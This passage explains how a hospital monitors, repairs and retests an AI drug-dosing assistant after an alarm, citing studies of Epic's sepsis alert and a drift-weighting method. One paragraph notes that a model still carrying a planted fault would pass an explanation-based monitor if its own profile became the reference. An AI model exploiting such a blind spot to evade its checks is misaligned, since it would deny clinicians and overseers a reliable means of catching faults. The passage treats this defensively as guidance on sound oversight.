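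Wong and colleagues later counted the same company's sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals around the start of the pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, so alerts per patient more than doubled. These counts don't show how many alerts were false, because the remaining patients may have been sicker.

The alert had also performed poorly before the pandemic. In another 2021 study, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues examined its results for Michigan patients in 2018 and 2019. It had an AUROC of 0.63 and, at the threshold they tested, missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Waiting for the hospital's old mix of patients to return therefore wouldn't alone have made the alert reliable. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients'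 data before using it.

### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify its cause, and finding the cause may take days. In the meantime, staff should tighten the assistant's limits. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95 would increase the share of questions it declines from 30 to 60 percent. At 2,000 questions a day, that means 1,200 referrals and 120 staff hours. The higher cut-off might not help if the errors come from a false protocol. A better temporary limit might be for a pharmacist to check every dose of the most dangerous drugs. If those drugs account for 140 answers a day, the checks would take 14 hours.

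To find the cause, the builders can sort the wrong answers by drug, protocol, ward and date. Suppose 10 of 15 errors come from three protocols that normally account for 4 percent of answers. The builders can repeat those 10 questions with corrected protocols, changing nothing else, as in the paired stress test. If the answers become right, the fault is in the store. If they stay wrong, the builders can try the previous version of the model, then the previous version of the search program.

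Sometimes the system can rely on another source while staff repair the faulty one. Shakhovska and colleagues tested this with a system that judged Reddit posts from their text and from facts about the author and community. When they corrupted the text, a simple average of the two sources gave an error rate of 45 percent. Giving less weight to a source whose inputs had drifted reduced this to 31 percent. When both sources were sound, however, the method raised the Reddit error rate from 22.7 to 25.4 percent, although the paper says it does not add errors in normal conditions. On a Kyiv news channel, the method didn't help when the text failed, because the other source was too weak.

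After a repair, the builders have to retest the assistant on cases they didn't use to find the fault. The old calibration set may no longer resemble the questions the assistant gets, so the cut-off based on it is no longer guaranteed and they need fresh labelled cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of answers are wrong, they need 149 tests without an error. But an assistant with a true error rate of 1 percent would meet that standard only 22 percent of the time. With 1,000 tests and up to 12 errors allowed, it would pass about 79 percent of the time.

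A pass is weaker evidence when the builders have tested several repairs. If they test three ineffective repairs separately, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). They should use a stricter standard for each test or decide in advance how to divide a total 5 percent risk of a false pass among the tests.

Shakhovska and colleagues would let a system return to service only when it passes both the prediction test and the explanation test again. They also suggest refreshing the reference profile for explanations during recovery. But if the repaired model still contains a planted fault and its own profile becomes the new reference, S is zero and the model passes the explanation test. Before refreshing the profile, the builders should check the model against an older version they trust and explain any large differences.

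The hospital can restore service in stages. At first, only pharmacists see the assistant's proposed doses, which they compare with their own. One ward then starts using it again, with 100 audits a day instead of 50, and the other wards follow later. The likelihood-ratio total restarts at 1 when the repaired assistant goes back into use. The temporary checks on dangerous drugs should stay until the new audits support removing them. Whoever maintains the store should add the cause of the alarm to the written envelope, with a variable that software can check and a limit for it.
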